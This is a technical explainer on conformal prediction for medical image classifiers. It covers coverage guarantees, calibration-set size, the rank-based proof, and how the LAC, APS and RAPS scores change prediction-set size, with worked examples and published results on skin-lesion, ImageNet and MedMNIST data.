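# Conformal prediction for medical image classifiers: coverage guarantees and the width of sets and intervals

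## What a prediction set or interval adds to a classifier's answer

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a set or range of answers. With a medical image classifier, the result is a list of possible diagnoses. With a model that estimates a quantity such as bone age, it is a range of values. The user chooses in advance how often the result may miss the truth, for example in 10% of cases, and the method adjusts the length of the list or range to keep to that rate on average. The method leaves the trained model unchanged and needs some labelled images, often a few hundred, that were not used in training. It makes no assumption about how the model works, but it does assume that the labelled and new images are exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

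With conformal prediction, even a weak model meets the coverage target, but its prediction sets are so large or its intervals so wide that a doctor learns little from them. How useful the method is in a clinic depends on how large the sets and intervals are for real images.

### Softmax probabilities and overconfidence

An image classifier is a neural network that has learned from labelled images to sort new ones into a fixed list of classes, say eight kinds of skin lesion. Its last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into numbers that look like probabilities:

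p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and K is the number of classes. The p_k values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The software usually reports the class with the largest p_k as its answer and that p_k as its confidence.

This arithmetic does not ensure that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Statisticians call a classifier calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed that accurate networks are often poorly calibrated. They compared an old 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on photographs from 100 everyday classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was right more often, but its average confidence was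 well above its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues suggest that miscalibration arises during training, which lowers a penalty that depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the penalty by moving the probabilities of those correct answers closer to 1, and a network with many adjustable weights has plenty of room for that. In one run, late in training, the penalty on unseen test images rose while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities became less reliable even as it picked the correct class more often. The researchers saw more miscalibration in deeper and wider networks and in those with less regularization (restraints on the weights during training), though they did not claim to have proved the cause.

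Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve a classifier's calibration. It divides all the logits by one number, fitted on held-out images, before the softmax, and leaves the order of the classes unchanged. A skin-lesion classifier described in *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reached an expected calibration error of 0.91% after this step, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average across bands of confidence. The average can be this low even when the gap is large for one rare disease. Temperature scaling also works less well under distribution shift, when the data met in use differ from the calibration data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that calibration error rose under distribution shift for every model in the comparison, even after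 temperature scaling.

Conformal prediction is also vulnerable to distribution shift, because its guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. It adds to a recalibrated probability a guarantee on how often the output contains the truth, which holds for any network and a finite number of images. A prediction set also lists the alternative diagnoses, which a single diagnosis with its probability omits even when that probability is accurate.

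### One skin lesion, three candidate diagnoses

In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) tested an eight-class classifier on a public collection of skin-lesion images, and it was right about 70% of the time. For one image of a squamous cell carcinoma, the classifier gave 43.88% to basal cell carcinoma, 42.53% to squamous cell carcinoma and 12.56% to actinic keratosis, a patch of sun damage that can turn into squamous cell carcinoma. An ordinary classifier would report basal cell carcinoma and be wrong. A doctor who saw the 44% beside that answer would know it was uncertain, but not what the main alternative was. The prediction set for this image contains all three diagnoses, including the correct one. Squamous cell carcinoma spreads to other organs more often than basal cell carcinoma does,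 so the set gives the doctor a reason to take a sample before choosing a treatment.

A prediction set can be built from the softmax values alone by adding classes, from the most probable downward, until their probabilities sum to more than 90%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, found that these sets miss their coverage target because the probabilities are wrong. Conformal prediction corrects the cut-off using a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training. For example, if the sets must include 93% of the probability to contain the true class for 90% of those images, 93% becomes the cut-off for new patients.

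A prediction set resembles a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, which a doctor narrows with further tests. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) make this comparison in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* and argue that sets fit the way doctors reason. But a doctor may list an unlikely condition because missing it would be a disaster. A class enters a prediction set only when its score passes the threshold, so a melanoma with a very low softmax value stays out however grave the consequences. The doctor can also draw on the patient's history and consider any disease in the textbook, while this classifier has one image and eight classes. However, no doctor can state how often their differential diagnoses contain the true condition, whereas prediction sets come with a coverage guarantee.

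That stated frequency matters most for the diagnoses left off the list. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a patient whose most likely diagnosis is a stomach ache, but for whom it is equally or more important that the doctor rule out stomach cancer. A set that excludes stomach cancer helps only as far as the doctor can rely on it, and some sets omit the true diagnosis. For another image in the same skin collection, the set again held basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, but the lesion was a dermatofibroma, a harmless nodule, and nothing in the set indicated the error.

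### Error rate, coverage and size

The error rate, alpha, is the share of cases, chosen in advance, in which the set or interval may miss the truth. Coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the true label, so the target is 1 − alpha: an error rate of 10% means a target of 90%. For a new image X with true label Y and prediction set C(X), the guarantee reads

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − alpha.

The probability here is marginal coverage, an average over all patients and all the calibration sets one might have drawn. Overall coverage of 90% could come from 95% coverage among the nine in ten patients with common conditions and 45% among the one in ten with rare conditions. The basic method does not guarantee conditional coverage, which is coverage within a given class, patient group or kind of image.

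Even specialists confuse a procedure's coverage with the probability that one patient's set is correct. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes a patient who might have disease A, B, C or D and whose set at the 95% level is {B, D}, and interprets this as a 95% probability that the disease is B or D. The guarantee is only that, over many patients, 95% of the sets the procedure produces contain the true diagnosis. The probability for this patient may be higher or lower.

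Researchers measure coverage as the share of test images whose prediction set contains the true class. They also report set size, the average number of classes in a set, or width, the length of a prediction interval. They need both figures because a program can reach high coverage without using the images. If there are eight possible skin diagnoses, listing all eight for every image gives 100% coverage, and listing all eight for a randomly chosen 90% of images and none for the rest gives exactly 90%.

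Conformal prediction can meet its coverage target even when the network is useless. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the case where the scores are pure random noise. The sets are then random samples of the classes, just large enough to reach the target. With eight classes and a target of 90%, they contain about seven classes per image (0.9 × 8 = 7.2) and carry no information about the correct class. Coverage close to the target therefore shows that the method was applied correctly to suitable data, but it is almost no guide to how good the classifier is.

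For any given model, a lower error rate requires larger sets or wider intervals. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues measured this effect in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, using a standard data set of Boston house prices, which run from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars. With one version of their model, the median interval was 9,700 dollars wide at 90% confidence, 11,700 at 95%, and 15,000, or a third of the price range, at 99%. At 100%, the method has to return every possible value, so the interval is uninformative.

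Prediction sets can also add little when the coverage target is below the classifier's accuracy. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, trained a network to recognise 11 organs in abdominal CT images, and it was right 93.2% of the time. With a coverage target of 90% and a common version of the method, tuned for the smallest average set size, all but 10 of 17,778 test images got a set with exactly one class. The network's single answers already beat the target, so a second class was rarely needed, and a radiologist would have seen much the same output as without the method. Only six of the ten larger sets contained the right organ. A user who wants set size to flag doubtful images has to choose a coverage target above the network's accuracy, or use a version of the method that isn't tuned for the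 smallest average size.

### Classes, grades and measurements

The coverage guarantee has the same form whatever the model predicts, but what the size of the set or interval means depends on the type of prediction. Skin diagnoses have no natural order, so a prediction set can contain any combination of them, and its size is the number of diagnoses it contains. A set of three harmless conditions leads to a different decision than a set of two harmless conditions and a melanoma, even though the sets are the same size.

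Many medical labels are ordered grades. A radiologist may grade the narrowing of the spinal canal on a scan as absent, mild, moderate or severe. A prediction set containing "mild" and "severe" but not "moderate" would make little sense, so a prediction interval, an unbroken run of grades such as mild to moderate, suits these labels better. Its width is the number of grades it contains. Because this scale has only four grades, an interval of width three excludes just one.

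For a measurement, such as a child's bone age estimated from an X-ray of the hand, the prediction interval is a range of values around the estimate. Its width is in the units of the measurement, here months, and is not limited by a number of classes. Whether the interval is narrow enough depends on the decision. It settles whether the measurement is above or below a treatment limit only if it lies entirely on one side of that limit, so a wide interval can be enough where a much narrower one is not.

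### From the 1990s to medical images

Vladimir Vovk, once a student of the probability theorist Andrey Kolmogorov, developed conformal prediction with Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, its core idea goes back to Kolmogorov's interest in randomness in finite sequences, particularly in how atypical one element looks among the others. That idea became the nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate label fits an image. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik modified the support-vector machine, a leading classifier of the time, to give a measure of the evidence for each prediction along with the prediction.

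These early versions were slow because they repeated the computation for every new case. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data in two, training the model once on one part, measuring its errors on the other, and reusing those errors for every later case. They reported that the intervals were somewhat worse but the method was far faster. This inductive version, now usually called split conformal prediction, is the one that suits large neural networks, which take a lot of computation to train even once. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing the field's standard book with Vovk.

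In 2009, a team led by Papadopoulos applied conformal prediction to a simple neural network that diagnosed abdominal pain from 33 symptoms, as *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) describes. The review *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* found only 14 papers on clinical prediction, not counting image analysis, in an April 2021 literature search.

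In 2020 Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal prediction on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With one deep network and a coverage target of 90%, an existing score gave sets of 19 classes on average. Their modified score gave sets of 2 at nearly the same coverage, which made the output short enough to read. Researchers began applying the method to medical images in the same years. The review *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* lists work by Wieslander and colleagues on tissue images, by Olsson and colleagues on prostate biopsies (published in 2022) and by Lu and colleagues on grading spinal narrowing. Lu's group also tried the method on 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. At the end of 2022 Angelopoulos and Bates described hospital deployments as yet to come.

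Bellotti and Zhao, like Lu and colleagues, hope that guaranteed coverage will make clinicians more willing to trust systems whose workings they cannot inspect. Bellotti and Zhao also see a use for it in governing AI. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, doubt the guarantee means much to a hospital that calibrates once on a small set of images, and warn that relying on it blindly could give an "unwarranted sense of safety".

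## The calibration step and the proof of coverage

Split conformal prediction trains a network once and then fixes a single threshold on the calibration set. Its coverage guarantee follows from counting positions in a sorted list of scores, so it holds regardless of the network's quality.

### The procedure

The developers of a classifier set some labelled images aside before training. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 in their main example. The procedure then has four steps.

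1. Train the network on the other images and freeze it.
2. Give each of the n calibration images a nonconformity score, using its true label. A simple choice is one minus the softmax value of the true class, s(X, Y) = 1 − p_Y(X). If the network gives the true class 0.95, the score is 0.05. If it gives the true class only 0.10, the score is 0.90.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the score at rank r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉ as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
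4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label that scores at or below the threshold: C(X) = {y : s(X, y) ≤ q}.

With this score, step 4 keeps every class whose softmax value is at least 1 − q. The threshold stays the same for all later images, so a new patient's image needs only one pass through the network.

The calibration images have to be new to the network. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that a model usually fits its own training data better than fresh data. Scores from training images would therefore be too low, which would make the threshold too low and the sets miss the true label too often. A less obvious mistake is to compare two networks on the calibration images, keep the one with the lower error and then calibrate it on the same images. The guarantee no longer holds, because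 the choice of network already depends on those images. The training images can come from anywhere, since only the calibration images and the new images have to be exchangeable.

### A worked example with 19 images

Suppose a hospital calibrates an eight-class skin-lesion classifier on 19 labelled photographs and gets these scores, invented for illustration and already sorted:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.32, 0.39, 0.47, 0.56, 0.66, 0.75, 0.86, 0.94

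For an error rate of 0.10, the rank is 20 × 0.90 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.86, so a class enters the set if its softmax value is at least 0.14. For an error rate of 0.05, the rank is 19 and the threshold is 0.94, so a softmax value of 0.06 is enough. For an error rate of 0.01, the rank is 19.8, rounded up to 20. There is no 20th score, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and returns every class.

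The misclassified squamous cell carcinoma from the previous section is a good test case. Its softmax values were about 44% for basal cell carcinoma, 43% for squamous cell carcinoma, 13% for actinic keratosis, and no more than about 1% for any other class.

| Error rate | Rank | Threshold | Prediction set for this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.86 | basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma |
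| 0.05 | 19 | 0.94 | basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis |
| 0.01 | 20 | infinite | all eight classes |

With 19 calibration images and an error rate of 0.01, the prediction set contains all eight classes for every photograph, however clear, so the increase from three classes to eight is not due to this lesion.

### The smallest calibration set that works

The threshold is finite only if the rank is no larger than n, the number of calibration scores. This requires (n + 1)(1 − alpha) ≤ n, which rearranges to

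n ≥ 1/alpha − 1.

A 90% target needs at least 9 calibration images, a 95% target at least 19, a 99% target at least 99 and a 99.9% target at least 999. With fewer images, the method can still meet its target only by listing every class or, for a measurement, by returning an unbounded interval.

With the minimum of 19 calibration images at the 95% level, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one blurred or mislabelled image can determine the size of every later prediction set. If that score were 0.995 instead of 0.94, the sets would include any class with a softmax value of 0.5% or more. The minimum is also much too small because coverage varies a good deal between small calibration sets.

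Papadopoulos (2008), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction*, chose calibration set sizes one less than a multiple of 100, such as 199 and 999. Step 3 then needs no rounding at the usual coverage levels. With 199 images, the rank is 190 for 95% coverage and 198 for 99%.

### Exchangeability

The proof assumes only that the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable. Let Z_1, …, Z_n be the calibration images with their true labels, and let Z_(n+1) be the new image with its true label, which is still unknown. These n + 1 items are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Informally, someone who saw all the items in shuffled order could not tell which one came from the new patient.

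Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are images drawn at random without replacement from one archive, even though they are not independent, since each draw changes what remains. Exchangeability fails when the new images come from a different scanner or a different mix of patients, though weighted conformal prediction can sometimes correct for this.

Exchangeability can also fail within a single hospital, when one patient supplies several calibration cases. Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, used spine scans that yield up to 18 gradings per patient. Gradings from the same spine tend to resemble one another, so 180 gradings from ten patients are not exchangeable with a grading from an eleventh. Drawing one grading at random from each patient restores exchangeability, but leaves ten calibration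 cases instead of 180.

### The rank argument

Let S_1, …, S_n be the calibration scores and S_new the score of the new image with its true label. For now, suppose that no two scores are equal.

1. The network is frozen, so the same fixed formula produces all n + 1 scores. Reordering the images only reorders the scores, which means that the scores are exchangeable too.
2. Sort all n + 1 scores together. Because they are exchangeable, S_new is equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 positions. The probability that it lands in position r or lower is r/(n + 1).
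3. S_new lands in position r or lower exactly when it is no larger than the r-th smallest calibration score, which is the threshold q.
4. By step 4 of the procedure, the true label enters the prediction set exactly when S_new ≤ q.

Putting these together gives

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = r/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − alpha.

Equal scores can only raise this probability. In the example with 19 images, the new score has 20 possible positions, and the true label enters the set for 18 of them, or 90%.

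The argument also explains the "+ 1" in the rank, which accounts for the new image. With ten calibration images and a 90% target, the formula gives the tenth smallest score and a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Nine of the ten calibration images score at or below the ninth smallest score, but using that score would give a coverage of only 9/11, or 82%, because the new image's score could rank in any of eleven positions.

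The probability r/(n + 1) is an average over repeated draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Sousa (2022), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction*, checked it on 506 Boston house prices by re-splitting the data 10,000 times and calibrating on a quarter of the houses each time. Average coverage was 90.62%, and the formula gives 90.55% (115/127). A single split gave 92.9%. When Sousa calibrated a classifier of everyday photographs with the same 90% target, one run gave 88.18%. A hospital that calibrates once gets one such draw, and Kladny and colleagues base their doubts on this.

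### The upper bound and empty sets

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the rank, so when no scores are equal,

1 − alpha ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) < 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1).

With 500 calibration images and a 90% target, coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%, and the upper bound is 90.2%. The method therefore adds almost no coverage beyond the target, so if the sets are large, the network and the score need that many classes to reach 90%.

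Ties between scores can break the upper bound on coverage. Papadopoulos gives an extreme case in which the score equals 1 for every image and every label. The threshold is then 1, every label enters every set, and coverage is 100% whatever the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* adds to the bound a term for the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Angelopoulos and Bates note that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores removes ties.

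Because of the upper bound on coverage, a very accurate network can produce many empty prediction sets. In one of Papadopoulos's experiments, a network chose among seven actions for a space shuttle from sensor readings and was wrong in 0.04% of 14,500 test cases. With a 90% target, 10.92% of its prediction sets were empty and none held more than one label. The method had to miss about one case in ten, and because the network's top choice was almost always correct, it did so by returning empty sets. Many implementations avoid empty sets by always keeping the most probable class, which can push coverage well above the target.

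In a harder problem from the same experiments, the network had to recognise six kinds of soil in satellite images, and it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Papadopoulos calibrated it on 199 images and tested it on 2,000.

| Target | Cases missed | Sets with more than one label | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.59% | 3.02% | 0.82% |
| 95% | 4.67% | 15.58% | 0% |
| 99% | 1.11% | 39.28% | 0% |

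The share of missed cases stayed close to the chosen error rate at all three levels, but the share of ambiguous answers rose from 3% to 39%.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't require an accurate network, softmax values that match real frequencies, a known distribution of images and diseases, or a large calibration set.

A two-class example shows how conformal prediction reaches its coverage target even with a useless network. Suppose a network is meant to tell scans with a tumour from scans without one, but its scores are random noise. With a 90% target and a large calibration set, about 90% of all scores fall below the threshold. The scores of the right and wrong labels come from the same noise, so each label independently enters the set with probability 0.9. Then 81% of scans get both labels, 18% get one label and 1% get none. Half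 of the one-label sets contain the right label by chance, so coverage is 81% + 9% = 90%.

A doctor who relied only on this network's single-label prediction sets would be wrong half the time, even though the method meets its 90% coverage target overall.

The proof also guarantees coverage only on average over many patients, not for each individual patient. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) uses classical results on statistical tests to show that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual image unless its sets are uselessly large.

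### Full conformal prediction and its cost

Split conformal prediction pays for its simplicity by keeping the calibration images out of training. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses every labelled image for both purposes. For a new image X, it goes through the candidate labels one at a time. For each label y, it

1. adds the pair (X, y) to the n labelled images, as if y were known to be correct;
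2. trains a new network on all n + 1 images;
3. scores all n + 1 images with that network;
4. keeps y if the score of the new image is no larger than the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉ among the other n.

For the candidate that is the true label, the n + 1 labelled images are exchangeable and the network has trained on all of them alike, so the rank argument applies as before. The networks trained on wrong labels affect how many extra labels enter the set, but not the coverage. The training must not depend on the order of the images. Tibshirani and colleagues note that a valid set is still possible without that property, but it requires comparing every reordering of the data.

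Both forms of the method amount to a test of whether the new image, with label y attached, looks like one more item from the same pile. The p-value of the test is

p_y = (1 + number of other images that score at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

and the method keeps every label with p_y > alpha. In the example with 19 images, actinic keratosis has a score of about 0.87, and only one calibration score, 0.94, is as high. Its p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, so the method drops it at an error rate of 0.10 and keeps it at 0.05. The smallest possible p-value with 19 images is 1/20, which is why no label can be ruled out at 0.01.

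Full conformal prediction has to train one network per candidate label for every new image. Papadopoulos estimated that this would have taken about 183 days for the satellite images, since 2,000 test images with six labels each need 12,000 training runs of 22 minutes. The estimate for the shuttle data was 53 years. The split version took 18 minutes for the satellite images and about three hours for the shuttle data. The problem is worse for a measurement such as bone age, which has infinitely many candidate values, so the method has to try a grid of them.

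The split version lost little accuracy in these experiments. Setting aside 199 of the 4,435 satellite training images for calibration raised the network's error from 10.24% to 10.40%, and setting aside 999 of the 43,500 shuttle cases made no difference. The loss matters more when labelled images are scarce, as is common for rare diseases, because the few available images have to be divided between training and calibration.

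Several methods try to avoid losing training data to calibration without the computation that full conformal prediction requires. Cross-conformal prediction and the related jackknife+ train a small number of networks on different parts of the data, so that every image is used for both training and calibration. Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, train a network once and estimate how its weights would shift if the new case joined the training data. On standard regression benchmarks, their intervals were often narrower than those of split conformal prediction and met the coverage target in most cases, but the approximation loses the exact coverage guarantee.

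For medical images, access to the network can matter as much as computing time. Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz calibrated the outputs of their spine-grading network without changing the network itself, because a hospital that buys such software as a medical device will probably be able to obtain predictions from it but not retrain it. A hospital in that position can use split conformal prediction, which needs only the network's outputs and some labelled scans, but not full conformal prediction, which requires retraining.

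## How the choice of score decides the size of the sets

The coverage proof holds for any nonconformity score, so the choice of score affects how large the sets are and which images get the large ones, but not how often the sets contain the true class. Most work on image classifiers uses one of three scores that need only the softmax values: LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier), APS (adaptive prediction sets) and RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets).

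### The three formulas

For one image and one candidate label y, let p be the softmax value of y. Let r be the rank of y when the classes run from most to least probable, and let B be the sum of the softmax values of all classes ranked above y. The scores are

LAC: s = 1 − p

APS: s = B + u · p

RAPS: s = B + u · p + lambda · max(0, r − k_reg)

LAC, the score used in the earlier example with 19 photographs, depends only on the softmax value of the label y. APS adds the softmax values of all labels ranked above y to u times y's own value, where u is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every label of an image. In the plain version of APS, u is 1, so the score is the running total up to and including y. In the randomised version, the software draws a new u for each image.

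RAPS adds a penalty of lambda to the APS score for each rank after the first k_reg. When lambda is zero, RAPS is the same as APS.

### One clear image and one ambiguous image

Suppose a classifier sorts skin photographs into six classes, and calibration at a 90% coverage target gives thresholds of 0.80 for LAC, 0.95 for APS and 0.96 for RAPS. RAPS uses lambda = 0.1 and k_reg = 2, and u = 1. These numbers are invented.

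For the clear photograph, the softmax value is 0.94 for an ordinary mole and 0.03 for melanoma, and the other four classes share the remaining 0.03. The mole scores 0.06 with LAC and 0.94 with APS and RAPS, and each score is below the threshold for its method. Melanoma scores 0.97 with all three methods and is left out of the set. The doctor therefore sees the single answer "mole" with any of the three scores.

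For the ambiguous photograph the scores diverge:

| Class | Softmax | LAC score (threshold 0.80) | APS score (threshold 0.95) | RAPS score (threshold 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mole | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Actinic keratosis | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
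| Dermatofibroma | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

LAC returns melanoma and mole. APS also returns seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, and basal cell carcinoma. RAPS drops basal cell carcinoma because a penalty of 0.2 for ranking fourth raises its score from 0.91 to 1.11.

### Why LAC gives the smallest sets, and sometimes none

LAC includes every class whose softmax value is above a fixed threshold, here 0.20. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that this rule has the smallest average set size of any rule with the same coverage, provided the softmax values equal the true probabilities.

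To get the highest coverage for a given average set size, a rule has to list every class whose probability is above a single threshold, the same for all patients. Suppose a rule instead lists a class with a 9% chance of being right for one patient and leaves out a class with a 17% chance for another. Swapping the two keeps the total number of listed classes the same and raises the expected number of sets that contain the true class.

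The same reasoning explains why LAC can return empty sets. If the threshold is 0.20 and the six softmax values for a blurred photograph all lie between 0.15 and 0.19, the set is empty. Even the best guess would be right less than one time in five, and LAC gains more coverage per listed class on other images. With K classes the top softmax value is at least 1/K, so an empty set is possible only if the threshold is higher than 1/K. Sadinle and colleagues name three situations that lead to empty sets: a high allowed error rate, classes that are easy to tell apart, and images that resemble none of the classes. A doctor cannot tell from the empty set which of these applies.

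Sadinle and colleagues offer two remedies for empty sets. The simpler one fills each empty set with the answer of an ordinary classifier. The other lowers the thresholds step by step, adding as few extra labels as possible, until no image has an empty set. It is slower, but it can return two or three candidates where the simpler remedy would return one arbitrary answer.

LAC's sets stay small in practice even though softmax values are not true probabilities. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the scores on ImageNet, using a 152-layer network and a 90% coverage target. The average set had 1.76 classes with LAC, 2.09 with RAPS and 10.4 with APS.

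LAC achieves this by often leaving the true class out of its sets for hard images. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, objected that a single threshold treats an image with one dominant class like an image where all classes are about equally likely. The ImageNet results support this. LAC's sets contained the true class for practically every image where the network ranked that class first, for 23% of images where that class ranked fourth to sixth, and for none where it ranked seventh or lower. Sets for the last two groups averaged no more than three classes. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) likewise describes LAC's sets as similar in size however difficult the image is.

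### Why APS sets grow with difficulty

Romano and colleagues start from a hypothetical classifier that gives the true class probabilities for each image. Its prediction set would add classes, most probable first, until their probabilities total at least 90%. Each image would then have at least 90% coverage, and sets would be larger for ambiguous images than for clear ones. APS follows the same procedure, but uses the network's softmax values in place of the true probabilities and a calibrated cut-off in place of 90%.

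Randomisation comes from the same ideal. A set includes each class entirely or not at all, so the total probability of its classes usually exceeds the target. Romano and colleagues give an example with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a target of 50%. Always including the first class gives 60% coverage. Randomly leaving it out one time in six gives exactly 50%, but the set is empty whenever the class is left out.

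Random draws can change the set for the same photograph. Randomised scores run lower, so suppose the threshold for the six-class example falls to 0.925. Actinic keratosis then enters the ambiguous photograph's set if 0.91 + 0.06u ≤ 0.925, which means the random draw u must be at most 0.25. The doctor gets five classes one time in four and four classes otherwise. The clear photograph gets an empty set in about 1.6% of draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues regard this randomness as unimportant because it changes a set by at most one class, but in a set of two or three diagnoses that class can be melanoma.

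Without randomisation, when u is fixed at 1, the images the classifier is most confident about can get empty sets. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a photograph with a softmax value of 0.97 for its top class gets an empty set. The algorithm of Angelopoulos and colleagues avoids this by also including the class that takes the total softmax value past the threshold, which makes coverage somewhat higher than the target.

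The long lists on ImageNet have a different cause. For any given image, hundreds of the 1,000 classes have tiny softmax values, and their order is mostly random. When the true classes of some calibration images rank far down among these, APS needs a high threshold to cover them, so every later set includes some of these unlikely classes. In the test with the 152-layer network, 552 of 20,000 images got sets of more than 100 classes.

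### What the penalty in RAPS cuts off

The RAPS penalty makes it harder for classes in the tail to enter a set. At a lambda of 0.01 none of the 20,000 sets had more than 100 classes, and at a lambda of 1 none had more than five. Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved that no RAPS set has more than k classes, where k is the smallest number for which listing the top k classes for every image reaches the target coverage on the calibration images. This limit holds when lambda is 1 and k_reg is no larger than k.

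A small set for a hard image often misses the true class. Overall coverage stayed at 90% for every lambda, but with a lambda of 0.1, sets of seven to ten classes, which indicate uncertainty, contained the true class only 71% of the time. The 92% coverage of sets with zero or one class offset this shortfall.

Size-stratified coverage measures this imbalance by computing coverage separately for groups of images with similar set sizes. If every image had 90% coverage, every group would too, so a large gap from 90% in any group shows that coverage differs between kinds of image. With the 152-layer network, the largest gap from the target was 15.6 percentage points for LAC, 6.7 for APS and 3.9 for RAPS.

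That RAPS figure and the average size of 2.09 come from different ways of tuning lambda, so they do not describe the same sets. The researchers tried values from 0.001 to 0.5 to get the smallest sets, but only values up to 0.002 to get even coverage. With a lambda of 0.001, the average set had about seven classes. In both cases they tuned on images separate from the calibration set, so the coverage guarantee still held. Developers have to choose whether RAPS gives small sets or fairly even coverage.

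### Abdominal organs and bowel tissue

Octadion and colleagues compared these scores on two collections from *MedMNIST v2* (2021), a benchmark of medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. OrganAMNIST holds the CT images of 11 abdominal organs described earlier. PathMNIST holds microscope images of nine types of bowel tissue, which their network classified with 91.8% accuracy. Every experiment had a target coverage of 90%.

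| Method | OrganAMNIST: coverage | Mean size | Empty sets | PathMNIST: coverage | Mean size | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class alone | 93.2% | 1.00 | 0% | 91.8% | 1.00 | 0% |
| LAC | 80.5% | 0.82 | 18.0% | 73.0% | 0.74 | 25.7% |
| RAPS, tuned for size | 93.2% | 1.00 | 0% | 91.8% | 1.00 | 0% |
| RAPS, "adaptive" | 95.7% | 1.09 | 0% | 95.0% | 1.12 | 0% |

When tuned for size, RAPS produced the ten larger sets on OrganAMNIST described in the first section, and six of them contained the right organ. The researchers consider this 60% coverage a safety gap. If the true rate were 90%, six or fewer of ten sets would contain the right organ only about 1% of the time, so the shortfall is probably real. But ten images out of 17,778 are too few to estimate its size well. The bigger problem is that only these ten sets signaled doubt, although the network is wrong on about 1,200 images.

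The adaptive version sets lambda to make coverage as even as possible across set sizes. This is nearly the same rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2020, though Octadion and colleagues present it as their own proposal. Their version adds one size group and two candidate values, one of which is zero. In the study's follow-up tests on OrganAMNIST, the rule selected a lambda of zero in every configuration, which removes the penalty. The improvement over size-tuned RAPS therefore appears to come from going back to plain APS.

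The adaptive version is still an improvement. On OrganAMNIST it gave 964 sets of two organs, 192 of three and 88 of four or more. Sets of two or three contained the correct organ 94.3% of the time, and single answers were correct 95.8% of the time. Compared with size-tuned RAPS, about 450 more images had the correct organ in their sets, and 1,244 images had a list instead of one answer. Many of the doubtful images involve the left kidney, which the network confuses with the right kidney and the spleen. On PathMNIST coverage was less even, and fell to 88.1% in one size group.

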